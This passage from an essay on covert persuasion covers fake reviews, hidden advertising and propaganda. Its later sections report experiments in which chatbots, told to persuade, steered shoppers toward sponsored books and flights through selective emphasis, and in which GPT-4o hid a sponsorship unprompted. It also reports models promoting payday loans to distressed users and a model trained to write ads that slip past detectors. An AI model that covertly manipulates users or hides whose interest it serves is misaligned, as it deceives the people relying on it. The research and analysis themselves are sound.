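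Most readers are more suspicious than that, and the effect depends on what they suspect. A reader might think that each post independently has an even chance of being a plant. The probability that any one post is favourable is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the capsule is good, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is useless. Each favourable post therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Five of them multiply to about 3.51, which gives a 78 percent probability that the capsule is good.

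Or she might think there is an even chance that one seller wrote all five posts, and that otherwise all five are honest. The probability of five favourable posts is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, about 0.664, if the capsule is good, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵, about 0.505, if it is useless. The ratio is only 1.31, which gives a 57 percent chance that the capsule is good.

| What the reader knows about the five favourable posts | Likelihood ratio for all five | Probability that the capsule is good |
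|---|---|---|
| Five honest users wrote them independently | 32 | 97% |
| Each has a separate even chance of being a plant | 3.51 | 78% |
| There is an even chance that one seller wrote them all | 1.31 | 57% |
| One seller wrote them all | 1 | 50% |

A reader at 78 percent and a reader at 57 percent started with the same suspicion of any single post. They differ only about whether the posts were faked independently or as a set. If sellers plant posts separately, it is unlikely that all five are fake, and the honest ones still carry information. If one seller may have written all five, their agreement is itself suspicious, since honest users are seldom unanimous. The reader should then think it 86 percent likely that the seller wrote the set.

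More praise widens the gap. If each of twenty favourable posts may have been planted separately, she should be more than 99 percent sure that the capsule is good. If one seller may have written all twenty, she should be back at just over 50 percent. A complaint would raise her confidence more than the extra praise. Four favourable posts and one unfavourable one take her to 84 percent if she assumes that a seller would never write the unfavourable one, so a seller who understands this will include a mild complaint.

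The enthusiast with fifty accounts is honest, but he has one opinion. Five of his posts should count as one and leave a reader 67 percent confident that he is right, but a reader who thinks they come from five people would reach 97 percent. Synthetic consensus depends on this mistake, whether the accounts belong to one hobbyist or to a swarm of AI personas. Forum readers don't make these calculations, and the figures are invented to illustrate how strong the posts are as evidence. How people actually respond to apparent popularity is a question for experiments.

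### True facts that a seller has picked

So far the seller has made things up, but it can mislead readers without doing so. Suppose twenty people have really tried the capsule, and the company uses a persona account to post five of their favourable comments, word for word. A reader who thinks these five users just happened to comment will go to 97 percent, as before.

The company could nearly always have found five such comments. If the capsule is useless, each customer still has a 0.4 chance of liking it, and the chance that at least five out of twenty do is about 95 percent. If the capsule is good, the chance is practically 100 percent. The ratio of these chances is about 1.05, so five true testimonials should raise the reader's confidence that the capsule is good from 50 percent to 51. She is mistaken about how the comments reached her, not about any customer, and this misleads her nearly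 as much as an invented customer would.

A reader who knows that a seller chose the evidence can learn from what is missing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, which began with papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A reader in such a model treats silence as bad news, provided she knows what the speaker wants and what evidence the speaker must have. If the capsule's maker advertises one successful trial and she knows it ran four, she can assume that the other three went badly. That gives a maker whose other trials went well a strong reason to publish them. Dana faces no such pressure, because nobody would think to ask a night-shift nurse about the other three trials.

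### A bias that both sides know about

The other family of theories covers claims that the listener can't check. It goes back to Crawford and Sobel (1982). *Strategic Information Transmission* studies a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a common version in which a single number, the bias, measures how far the sender's preferred action is above the one that is best for the receiver.

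Suppose a pharmacist can tell how many capsules a customer needs over the coming year, anywhere from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. He earns a commission and wants her to buy ten more than she needs, and they both know this. If she believed his exact figures, he would add ten. If she then subtracted ten, he would add twenty, and so on, so she can't learn anything from an exact figure.

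Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer messages can still be credible. The sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Here the most informative arrangement has two messages: "a few", meaning under 30, and "a lot", meaning over 30. The customer then buys the middle of the interval, 15 or 65. When she needs exactly 30, the pharmacist would like her to buy 40, and both purchases miss that by 25, so he is indifferent between the two messages. When she needs less than 30 he prefers that she buy 15, and when she needs more he prefers 65, so he has no reason to misreport. If his bias were 25 capsules or more, she would have no reason to believe anything he told her about how many she needs.

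If the customer doesn't know about the commission, she takes his figure at face value and buys ten too many every time, so her purchases average 60 when her needs average 50. If she does know, the commission makes her purchases match her needs less closely, but they still average 50. Readers can likewise correct for an interest on average only if they know about it.

In the same example, the customer who knows about the commission misses her true need by 14.5 capsules on average, while the trusting customer misses by ten. Knowing about a small bias can therefore leave someone worse informed, because she can no longer take mostly accurate advice at face value. The trusting customer does better only because the pharmacist wants her to buy roughly what she needs. The company behind Dana wants a sale in every case, so its posts carry no information about whether the capsule works, and a reader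 who learns who wrote them loses nothing by ignoring them.

Forum posts also differ from the pharmacist's advice because readers may not know who wrote them, a difference this theory leaves out. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, observe that standard models of persuasion assume that the receiver knows who the sender is and what the sender wants. Someone reading a hotel review doesn't know whether a guest or the owner wrote it, and has to judge it as something either could have written.

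### Planted praise among honest praise

In August 1999, Britney Spears fans began to see messages on their online bulletin boards recommending a new singer, Christina Aguilera. Many came from employees of Electric Artists, a promotional firm, who wrote in the style of fans. Aguilera's first album entered the charts at number one, though it is impossible to say how much the messages contributed. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* opens with this campaign, and Mayzlin (2006) asks whether the method could keep working once customers know about it and rival firms use it too.

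In Mayzlin's model, two firms sell competing products at the same price, and one product is better. The firms know which, and so do some early buyers, who post honest recommendations of the better one. Each firm also posts anonymous praise of its own product. A new customer reads one random message before deciding what to buy. She can't tell who wrote it, but she knows firms plant messages. Mayzlin looked for an equilibrium, a state in which each firm posts the amount that maximizes its profit and the customer trusts messages exactly as much as she should.

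Where such an equilibrium exists, the customer should still follow the recommendation she reads, even though the firm with the worse product plants more favourable messages. Each additional message helps a firm less than the one before, and the better firm already has some free ones from honest buyers. The worse firm has to write all of its own, and because posting costs money, it stops before it catches up.

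Mayzlin's equations can be solved for a case in which honest buyers write three messages, the cost of each further message rises in proportion to the number a firm has already written, and a sale is worth 18 on the same scale. The firm with the better product then plants one message and the other firm plants two. Four of the six messages favour the better product, so the customer chooses correctly two times in three. She would choose correctly every time without the planted messages, and half the time without the forum.

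The result depends on how much posting costs the firms. If posting becomes a hundred times cheaper and nothing else changes, the firms plant about 20 and 21 messages alongside the same three honest ones, and the customer chooses correctly only 52 percent of the time. In 2006 Mayzlin could assume that this kind of promotion took a lot of labour. It couldn't be automated because posters had to know the community and write in their own words. Language models have removed much of that labour, though trusted accounts still cost money.

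The equilibrium in which messages persuade also depends on honest posters, and it disappears as their number falls towards zero. Mayzlin concluded that regulation matters most where honest posters are few and firms have a lot to gain, and gave forums about cancer treatments as a possible example.

Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, concluded that planting can make a forum more informative if firms with better products plant more. Suppose honest opinion would give two products 3 and 4 stars, and planting adds 0.2 to the worse one and 0.6 to the better. The gap grows from 1 star to 1.4, and readers who expect some inflation can tell the products apart more easily. If the worse product gets the extra 0.6 and the better one 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.6 and the forum becomes less informative.

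Better firms will plant more praise than worse firms if each extra bit is worth more to them after costs. This could happen on a shopping site where sales rise increasingly steeply with the rating, perhaps because top-rated products come first in the search results. A firm already near the top then gains most from another tenth of a star. Even so, Dellarocas found that in many settings where honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. They manipulate it anyway because customers expect inflated praise and would mark down a firm that didn't inflate its own.

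Data from Amazon suggest that sellers of worse products plant more reviews there. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) used a list of about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers in private Facebook groups, building on the data collection described in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022). They estimated which reviews were genuine and measured quality as the probability that a genuine reviewer gives five stars. This averaged 0.41 for products whose sellers bought reviews and 0.64 for the others. Planting itself could explain part of the gap, since customers misled by fake reviews are likely to leave angry genuine ones. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with a market where mainly the best sellers plant reviews. Dellarocas's favourable case therefore seems possible, but Amazon doesn't appear to fit it.

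### Hotels with something to gain

Researchers rarely have a list of who paid for what, but Mayzlin and colleagues found a way to detect planted reviews without identifying individual fakes. They compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

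TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher overall, averaging 3.52 stars against 3.95 on the other site, but this could reflect different tastes among the two sites' users. So the researchers asked whether the difference between the sites was larger for hotels whose owners, or whose neighbours' owners, had more to gain from faking reviews. They reasoned that a fake review helps one hotel, but an owner caught faking may suffer at every hotel the company runs. They cite an Irish hotel where an executive had solicited positive reviews, which led TripAdvisor to put a warning on that hotel and remove reviews from others in the same group. They therefore expected small owners and independent hotels to fake more than large owners and chains.

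The sample was 2,931 hotels in mid-sized American cities, with reviews collected in October 2011. The share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was 1.9 percentage points higher for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. When the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner, it was 4.7 points higher than for an isolated hotel. For a typical hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them bad, that is about six extra fake bad reviews. The study also found signs of self-praise. A typical hotel had 37 five-star reviews, and an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake ones than a chain hotel with a large owner.

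The evidence that hotels fake bad reviews of their neighbours is more convincing than the evidence that they fake good reviews of themselves. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews without any faking. It is much harder to see why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. In both cases the figures are differences between types of hotel, so the total amount of faking could be higher. The study did not measure how many travellers chose the wrong hotel because of fake reviews.

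Six or seven reviews in 120 is a small share, which does little damage if readers know about it and the planted reviews are independent of one another. In the capsule example, if one post in twenty is planted, five favourable posts still justify about 96 percent confidence, compared with 97 percent if none are. But these hotel owners were writing by hand in 2011, and they had to compete with many real guests.

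### Could hidden persuasion defeat itself?

If planted praise becomes common, readers may come to assume that all praise is planted. Praise would then stop persuading them, and sponsors would stop paying for it. On this view the problem limits itself, and after a few bad years, everyone would learn to ignore product recommendations from strangers.

Total disbelief isn't stable in Mayzlin's model. If customers ignored every recommendation, no firm would pay to plant one. The remaining recommendations would be honest, so customers would have good reason to follow them, and planting would be profitable again. Readers are therefore likely to give recommendations some weight, though less than before, and firms are likely to keep faking them. The objection does hold when planting costs almost nothing or hardly any honest people are posting. Hidden persuasion then stops working, but only because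 readers can no longer learn anything from the forum.

Selective doubt would be a better defence, since readers could ignore the planted posts and go on believing the rest. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether shoppers can do this. They showed 401 people ten Amazon product pages each and asked how likely it was that each product had bought fake reviews, paying them more for more accurate answers. The average answer was 42 percent for products that had bought reviews and 39 percent for products that hadn't. In a separate survey of 100 people who could also open the reviews, the averages were 35.2 and 34.8 percent. The participants could barely tell which products had bought reviews, although they were suspicious enough to overestimate how common the practice was. On average, they guessed that 31 percent of products did it, when the figure in the researchers' data was 19 percent.

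Sponsors also adapt to suspicious readers. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) models a market in which some readers believe every review and others allow for fakes. Each review claims a quality between 0 and 1. A fake reviewer who always claimed a perfect 1 would fool the believers, but wary readers would spot him, so he spreads his claims over a range above some threshold. If half of all reviews are fake, half of readers believe everything and all qualities are equally common, Knapp's equations give a threshold of about 0.76. A wary reader who sees a perfect score then estimates the quality at 0.51, barely above the market average of 0.50. The same reader takes a claim just above 0.76 almost at face value, because most fake reviews claim a higher quality than that. A fake review that mentions a small flaw can therefore persuade a reader who would dismiss a rave.

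As more readers become wary, fake reviews become more moderate. This helps the people who still believe everything, because the lies they believe are smaller. It harms those who were already wary, because the fakes now overlap with a larger share of honest reviews. In Knapp's numerical examples, making people aware is usually good overall, so the model supports warning people about fakes. But it gives no reason to expect that warnings will make the fakes disappear.

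Fake reviews still seem to pay on Amazon, even though shoppers have known about them for years. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports, from a 2025 version of the Gandhi study, that sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2 percent more units on average. The researchers estimated this by comparison with a simulated market free of fakes and suspicion, so the figure depends on their model of demand. Akesson and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of fake reviews more directly in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, an experiment in which 10,000 people in the United Kingdom chose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. According to Gandhi and colleagues, fake reviews made participants more likely to choose worse products, costing them about 12 cents per dollar spent.

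### Who pays for the doubt

When readers suspect that some posts are planted, they also discount honest praise. In the capsule example, an honest user's praise had a likelihood ratio of 2 when readers had no reason to suspect plants. If each post has an independent 50% chance of being a plant, the ratio falls to 1.29, even though her post is the same. Readers now need nearly three favourable posts to be moved as far as one moved them before. The honest user can't fix this by insisting that she is genuine, because a persona account would say that too. An honest complaint keeps its full weight as long as only the seller plants posts, so suspicion makes readers too pessimistic about good products. Where rivals plant complaints, as the hotel owners apparently did, honest complaints lose weight as well.

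In Knapp's model, even a real reviewer who wants to help other people choose well has a reason to understate how good an excellent product is. If she gives it the top score it deserves, wary readers will think her review is fake, and some will miss a product they would have liked. In equilibrium, she tells the truth about poor and middling products but gives everything above a threshold the same moderate score, so readers can't tell a very good product from an outstanding one.

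Suspicion costs honest sellers money. Shoppers in the Amazon survey were most suspicious of high ratings, particularly when a product had few reviews, so a good new product looks much like a bad one with paid reviews. The researchers then simulated a market with no fake reviews but with shoppers as suspicious as those in the survey. Honest sellers' profits were 1.7 percent lower than in a market with neither fake reviews nor suspicion. They were 3.2 percent lower with fake reviews and trusting shoppers, and 4.9 percent lower with both fake reviews and suspicion. UCLA Anderson Review's account of the later version of the study attributes more of honest sellers' losses to suspicion, so the split between the two causes is uncertain. The estimates of the total loss are closer, at 4.1 percent of honest sellers' unit sales in one version and 4.4 percent in the other.

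In the 2024 simulations, fake reviews reduced consumer welfare by only 0.8 percent when shoppers trusted them, and suspicion alone left shoppers very slightly better off. Suspicion led shoppers to pass over good products, but it also forced sellers to compete on price because they could no longer stand out by their ratings. In the later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) likewise conclude that price competition largely offsets the harm mistrust does to consumers.

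That compensation works only if sellers can cut their prices. The woman who asked about sleep gets no discount when she stops believing the other people on the forum. There is also no compensation for the real nurse who slept badly for two years, found something that helped, and now can't get anyone to believe her.

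## How it differs from advertising

The labelled supplement ad in the sleep thread has the same purpose as Dana's post. A company paid for it, picked the flattering facts and hopes that a tired woman will buy something. The ad could list the same ingredients at the same price. Anyone who objects to Dana's post but tolerates the ad has to explain what the ad gives the reader that the post doesn't.

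The main benefit of labelling an ad is that a reader knows a seller is speaking and can discount the praise. She can also skip the ad and read the rest of the thread on the assumption that nobody paid for it. The ad carries the company's name too, so if its magnesium capsules turn out to contain no magnesium, she knows whom to complain about, and so do regulators and rival firms. By contrast, if readers catch an invented commenter lying, the company behind the account can invent another the next day.

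People worried about unmarked advertising long before the web. American newspapers of the late nineteenth century sold "reading notices", paid items that looked like news. In August 1912 Congress attached a rule to the Post Office's funding bill. It required newspapers and magazines using the cheap second-class postal rate to publish the names of their owners and editors. They also had to mark as "advertisement" any editorial or other reading matter that someone had paid them to print, whether or not it was accurate. Publishers who broke the rule faced a fine of $50 to $500. Publishers challenged the law as an attack on press freedom, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1913.

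### How recognising an ad changes it

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, is the standard account of how recognizing persuasion affects a reader. It describes an encounter between an agent, who is trying to persuade, and a target. The target draws on what she knows about the topic, the agent, and persuasion in general, including sellers' tactics and her own ways of dealing with them. Once she recognizes something the agent did as a tactic, it takes on a different meaning for her, and she responds to the tactic as well as to the message.

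In Dana's post, the melatonin pill that left her groggy seems like bad luck. A reader who knows that the capsule's maker wrote the post will see the same sentence as a criticism of a rival product, but she may still buy the capsule. Friestad and Wright did not treat coping with persuasion as the same thing as resisting it, and many people read ads to find out what is on sale.

People learn to recognize advertising tactics slowly, from experience and from hearing others talk about them, so a new tactic can work well until enough people have learned to spot it. Someone who has spent twenty years ignoring banner ads may have no habit that helps with a chatbot that describes one product more warmly than the others.

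### Native advertising and paid influencers

Native advertising is paid content made to resemble the editorial or user content around it. It usually carries a label, but most readers don't take it in. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article on a news page, and only 17 (7 percent) recognised it as advertising. People recognised it more often when the label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored", and when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the article. Those who recognised the ad generally thought worse of it, as Friestad and Wright's model would predict. Search ads have a similar problem. Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues surveyed 1,000 German internet users for *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2018) and found that only a small percentage could reliably tell the ads on a Google results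 page from the ordinary results.

Influencers, people with enough social media followers that companies pay them for mentions, often leave out the advertising label. In February 2024 the European Commission published a check of 576 influencers by consumer authorities. Of these, 97 percent posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it.

Advertising shades into covert persuasion by degrees, so it is hard to say where one ends and the other begins. A native ad with a small grey label hides its sponsor from most readers, though a careful one can find the name, and the publisher and the advertiser both remain answerable for its claims. A sponsor that picks the label because few people notice it is already being partly covert. An influencer who conceals a payment hides the sponsor from everyone, but she is a real person who can lose her followers. The company behind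 Dana hides itself completely and risks only an invented reputation.

### Five ways to sell a book

A chatbot that sells could fall almost anywhere on this scale. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested several positions on it in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. They preregistered both, filing their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

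The participants browsed 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so someone who ignored any promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Five groups of about 400 people shopped under different conditions. Each shopper in the four chat groups talked to one of five models, which were among the strongest available in early 2026 and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Which model a shopper got made no significant difference.

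Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

| Condition | What the shopper encountered | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | A normal search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
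| Chat, placement only | A chatbot that listed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally, with no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The same chatbot with instructions to talk shoppers into the sponsored books, and no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade, a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them | 55.5% | 35.1% |
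| Chat, hidden persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade without letting the shopper notice, and no label | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the two placement groups could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. The 61.2 percent persuasion rate and the detection rate of less than 10 percent come from different groups. When the model hid what it was doing, it persuaded 40.7 percent, still far more than placement alone.

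Detection scores were lowest on the search page, but there was also little to detect there, since its 22.4 percent isn't significantly above the 20 percent expected by chance. The search page is also a weak stand-in for ordinary advertising, because the sponsored books had a higher position but no slogan or sales copy, and they lacked the label that a real search engine would have added. The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive chatbot works better than a high position on the page, but not that it works better than a good advertisement.

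### How the models sold the books

Salvi and colleagues also classified the tactics in each conversation. When instructed to persuade, the models nearly always praised sponsored books in superlatives. They often linked these books to tastes the shopper had mentioned, and wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They gave unsponsored books caveats or flat descriptions that read like genre labels. False claims were rare, appearing about three percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest. Like the company that reposts five real testimonials, the models misled people mainly through selective emphasis.

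Playing down the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model gave the unsponsored ones more caveats and duller descriptions. The researchers didn't control which tactics a model used, though, so some shoppers may have both prompted these tactics and been easier to persuade.

The researchers then offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so shoppers steered by a chatbot seemed to value their choices as much as the others did. This makes sense if all five books on offer roughly matched what they had asked for, since a reader loses little by being nudged from one decent thriller to another.

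Finally, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. This is close to the discovery test. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat group with placement only. It barely changed on the search page. A 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book changed their minds. The debriefing described the study as research on manipulation, which may itself have put some people off.

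### Why the labels did so little

The researchers had predicted that labels and a warning would reduce the share of sponsored choices. The share fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two groups took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart. With groups of 400, the reported margins of error are consistent with anything from no effect to a cut of about 12 points. Even a 12-point cut would have left most of the chatbot's effect in place.

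At least some shoppers read the labels, since detection scores doubled. But the scores reached only 35.1 percent, which is low for people who had been warned and could see the word "Sponsored" next to the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers registered the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot argued. The fall after the debriefing supports this, because it was as large in the labelled group as in the others, as if those shoppers had learned something new.

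The position of the labels may also have mattered. A newspaper prints the word "advertisement" above the sales talk, but in the experiment the labels appeared beside the sponsored books, while much of the steering took place in grudging remarks about the unlabelled ones. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the shoppers knew that there was an agent but didn't recognise the tactic. Some models went further and presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality.

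### Is it the hiding or the selling?

The experiment allows a rough comparison between the effects of hiding and of selling well. Hiding the sponsor by leaving off the labels and the warning added an estimated 5.7 points. When the models had to hide their sales effort, the effect fell by 20.5 points because they gave up some of their best tactics. They wrote fuller descriptions of the unsponsored books and appealed less to the shopper's own tastes. Differences in tactics and style statistically accounted for more than 90 percent of the gap.

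So the selling accounted for most of the effect on shoppers' choices, but it is less clear how much the conversation contributed. No group saw a search page with glowing copy for the sponsored books and dull copy for the rest, which might have worked nearly as well. Tailoring the pitch to each shopper requires a conversation, but tailoring was less strongly linked to sponsored choices than caveats and flat descriptions were, and any web page could include those.

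If a chatbot with labels persuades almost as many people as one without, much of the harm will come from skilful selling done openly. This counts against the view that covert persuasion is the greater danger. However, the finding concerns cheap e-books, and the labels disclosed an interest that hardly affected the quality of the choice. A label on Dana's post would matter more, because it would reveal that the two years of insomnia never happened.

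Hiding a sponsor seems to wrong people even if they would have chosen the same thing anyway. Suppose a doctor takes money from a drug company and prescribes its pill, and the patient would have accepted the prescription even if he had known. He still seems to have a complaint, because the payment was something for him to weigh. Susser and colleagues would say that the doctor interfered with his decision, however it turned out. Even without refusing the pill, he might have used the information to get a second opinion or ask whether a cheaper drug would do. The shoppers in the experiment could not take their question to another shop or complain to anyone, so the study probably understates the value of a label. But a wrong that leaves everyone's choices unchanged is usually small, and it would take a great many such wrongs to outweigh the harm done by spam.

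### Advertisements woven into the answer

A label may change what people think of an adviser even if they keep taking the advice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot they built at the University of Michigan that put product recommendations inside its answers. The software assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics and built a profile of the user from the chat. It then randomly picked one of ten brands listed for the topic, as a stand-in for an auction, and the model worked the brand into its reply. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, two of the researchers give the example of people who asked for a diet and exercise plan and got one that suggested a particular calorie-tracking app.

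The 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads or one with ads and a disclosure. They rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers with no ads, even though the ads made the model slightly worse at standard tests. Participants who were shown the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, yet 49 percent of them noticed no ads. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot itself about its advertising, even though its independence was in doubt.

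The study had only about 60 people in each group and measured ratings, not purchases, so it is better evidence about what people notice than about what they buy. It fits with the book experiment, where labels improved detection but hardly changed choices.

Software may do better than people at spotting such ads. *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a research contest on advertising hidden in chatbot replies. The team's detectors scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means catching every ad without a false alarm. The team also trained a model to write ads that are hard to detect, and the contest's own detector caught 71 percent of those. A sponsor that can test its wording against a detector will presumably get more ads past it.

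### What a careful customer can do

Customers have an advantage over newspaper readers in that they can tell a chatbot how to answer. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a study by Wu and colleagues. In the main test, a model acted as a travel site's assistant. The site's standing instructions, which a customer would not see, included a mild request to favour certain airlines. The customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule at $500 to $700.

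Ten models with freely downloadable weights recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in an average of 46.9 percent of trials, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The researchers then added about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 percent. With two older OpenAI models, they fell from 53 percent to zero.

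The paper's title attributes the reduction to the table, but the customer also asked for the cheapest acceptable flight. A message that gave this rule without asking for a table lowered the rate to 2.4 percent, so the rule may account for most of the reduction. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective and left the rate at 20.1 percent. A sponsor's influence depends on the model having some discretion, and a customer who states a precise criterion removes most of that discretion.

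That is easy with flights, where the cheaper of two similar options is obviously better. The woman who can't sleep has no such criterion for supplements. She would also have to suspect the chatbot before thinking to write the extra sentence. The study tested models' replies, not whether people would add the sentence. The researchers also didn't try the added sentences in their most troubling test, in which models instructed to promote payday lenders replied to a customer in financial distress. The ten models named or promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

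Maier and colleagues also found that a model may conceal a sponsorship without being told to. When the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, GPT-4o brought up the sponsored flight in 79 of 100 trials, and in 71 percent of those trials it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. A company could end up persuading customers covertly just by asking a model for sales and not mentioning disclosure.

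### How chatbots carry advertising now

ChatGPT doesn't carry ads in the way these experiments did. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promised "answer independence", meaning that ads would not influence what ChatGPT says. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August, the ads had reached more than 40 countries and were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

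According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan may see an ad below an answer, while subscribers to more expensive plans see none. A separate system chooses the ad based on the current conversation and the advertisers' bids, and it may also use past chats if the user has left personalisation on. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that this system uses its own language model to interpret the conversation and run the auction. The model that writes the answer can't see the ad unless the user shares it. OpenAI doesn't accept political ads or place any ads near conversations about personal health, so a woman who asked ChatGPT about her insomnia should not see an ad for capsules below the reply.

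ChatGPT's ad label used to be "Sponsored", at the top left of the box, but Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported in June that it had become "Ad", on the right-hand side. "Ad" is plainer, but given how much position mattered for native advertising, the move could have as much effect as the new wording, for better or worse.

A named seller in a marked box is much the same arrangement that Congress imposed on newspapers in 1912. Google has moved its ads closer to the answer. In May 2026, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of new formats in AI Mode, its conversational search service. eCommerceNews describes one of them, Highlighted Answers, which places an ad within the list of products that AI Mode recommends. Google's Gemini model adds its own explanation of the product inside the ad, and the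 whole placement is labelled as sponsored. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) also reports paid listings in the middle of AI-written responses. These ads fit any reasonable definition of native advertising, and research on labelled articles gives some reason to doubt that most people will notice the label.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, September 2026). The Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) adds that the test involves some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The nearest comparison is the labelled chatbot in the book experiment, which persuaded more than half of its customers. But that chatbot appeared to be advising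 people on the whole catalogue. Someone who clicks on a mattress company's ad and talks to its agent is more like a customer in the company's shop, who expects to hear about its mattresses.

Users have a harder time checking whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers stay independent. In Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine a chatbot that recommends a hotel, and ask how the traveller could know whether the chain had paid for the mention. They report that many users believed ChatGPT's responses contained paid placements even before OpenAI began testing ads. These suspicions are not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. But users probably wouldn't notice if it did, since only 22 percent of the shoppers in the book experiment noticed any steering, even though the chatbot did nothing to hide it. The promise also covers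 only what advertisers pay OpenAI for, not what outsiders plant on the web for chatbots to repeat.

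## How it differs from propaganda and influence operations

If a political party had invented Dana to praise a candidate, her post would be propaganda, which is an organised attempt to shape what a public believes or does for the benefit of whoever directs it. The source of propaganda doesn't have to be hidden. An election poster with the party's name at the bottom is also propaganda.

Writers on propaganda classify it by how openly it states its source. White propaganda names its source correctly, grey propaganda leaves the source vague or tells only part of the truth about it, and black propaganda names a false one. The BBC's German service was white because it broadcast to wartime Germany in the BBC's own name. Radio Free Europe, which began broadcasting to the Soviet bloc in 1950, was grey. It presented itself as an American station funded by private donations, but the CIA secretly supplied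 most of its money for most of its first two decades. British officials started a black station, Gustav Siegfried Eins, in 1941, on which a German exile played "the Chief", a foul-mouthed Prussian officer who was loyal to the army and disgusted with Nazi party officials. The Chief insulted Churchill in his first broadcast so that listeners would take him for a patriot, much as a seller might put a mild complaint into a fake review to make it seem honest.

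Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion* includes accuracy in the same scale, with white propaganda mostly true and black propaganda full of lies. It is more useful to treat source and accuracy separately, since a ministry can lie in its own name and Dana's post gives the right price. On a scale of source alone, only grey and black propaganda are covert persuasion.

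### What counts as an influence operation

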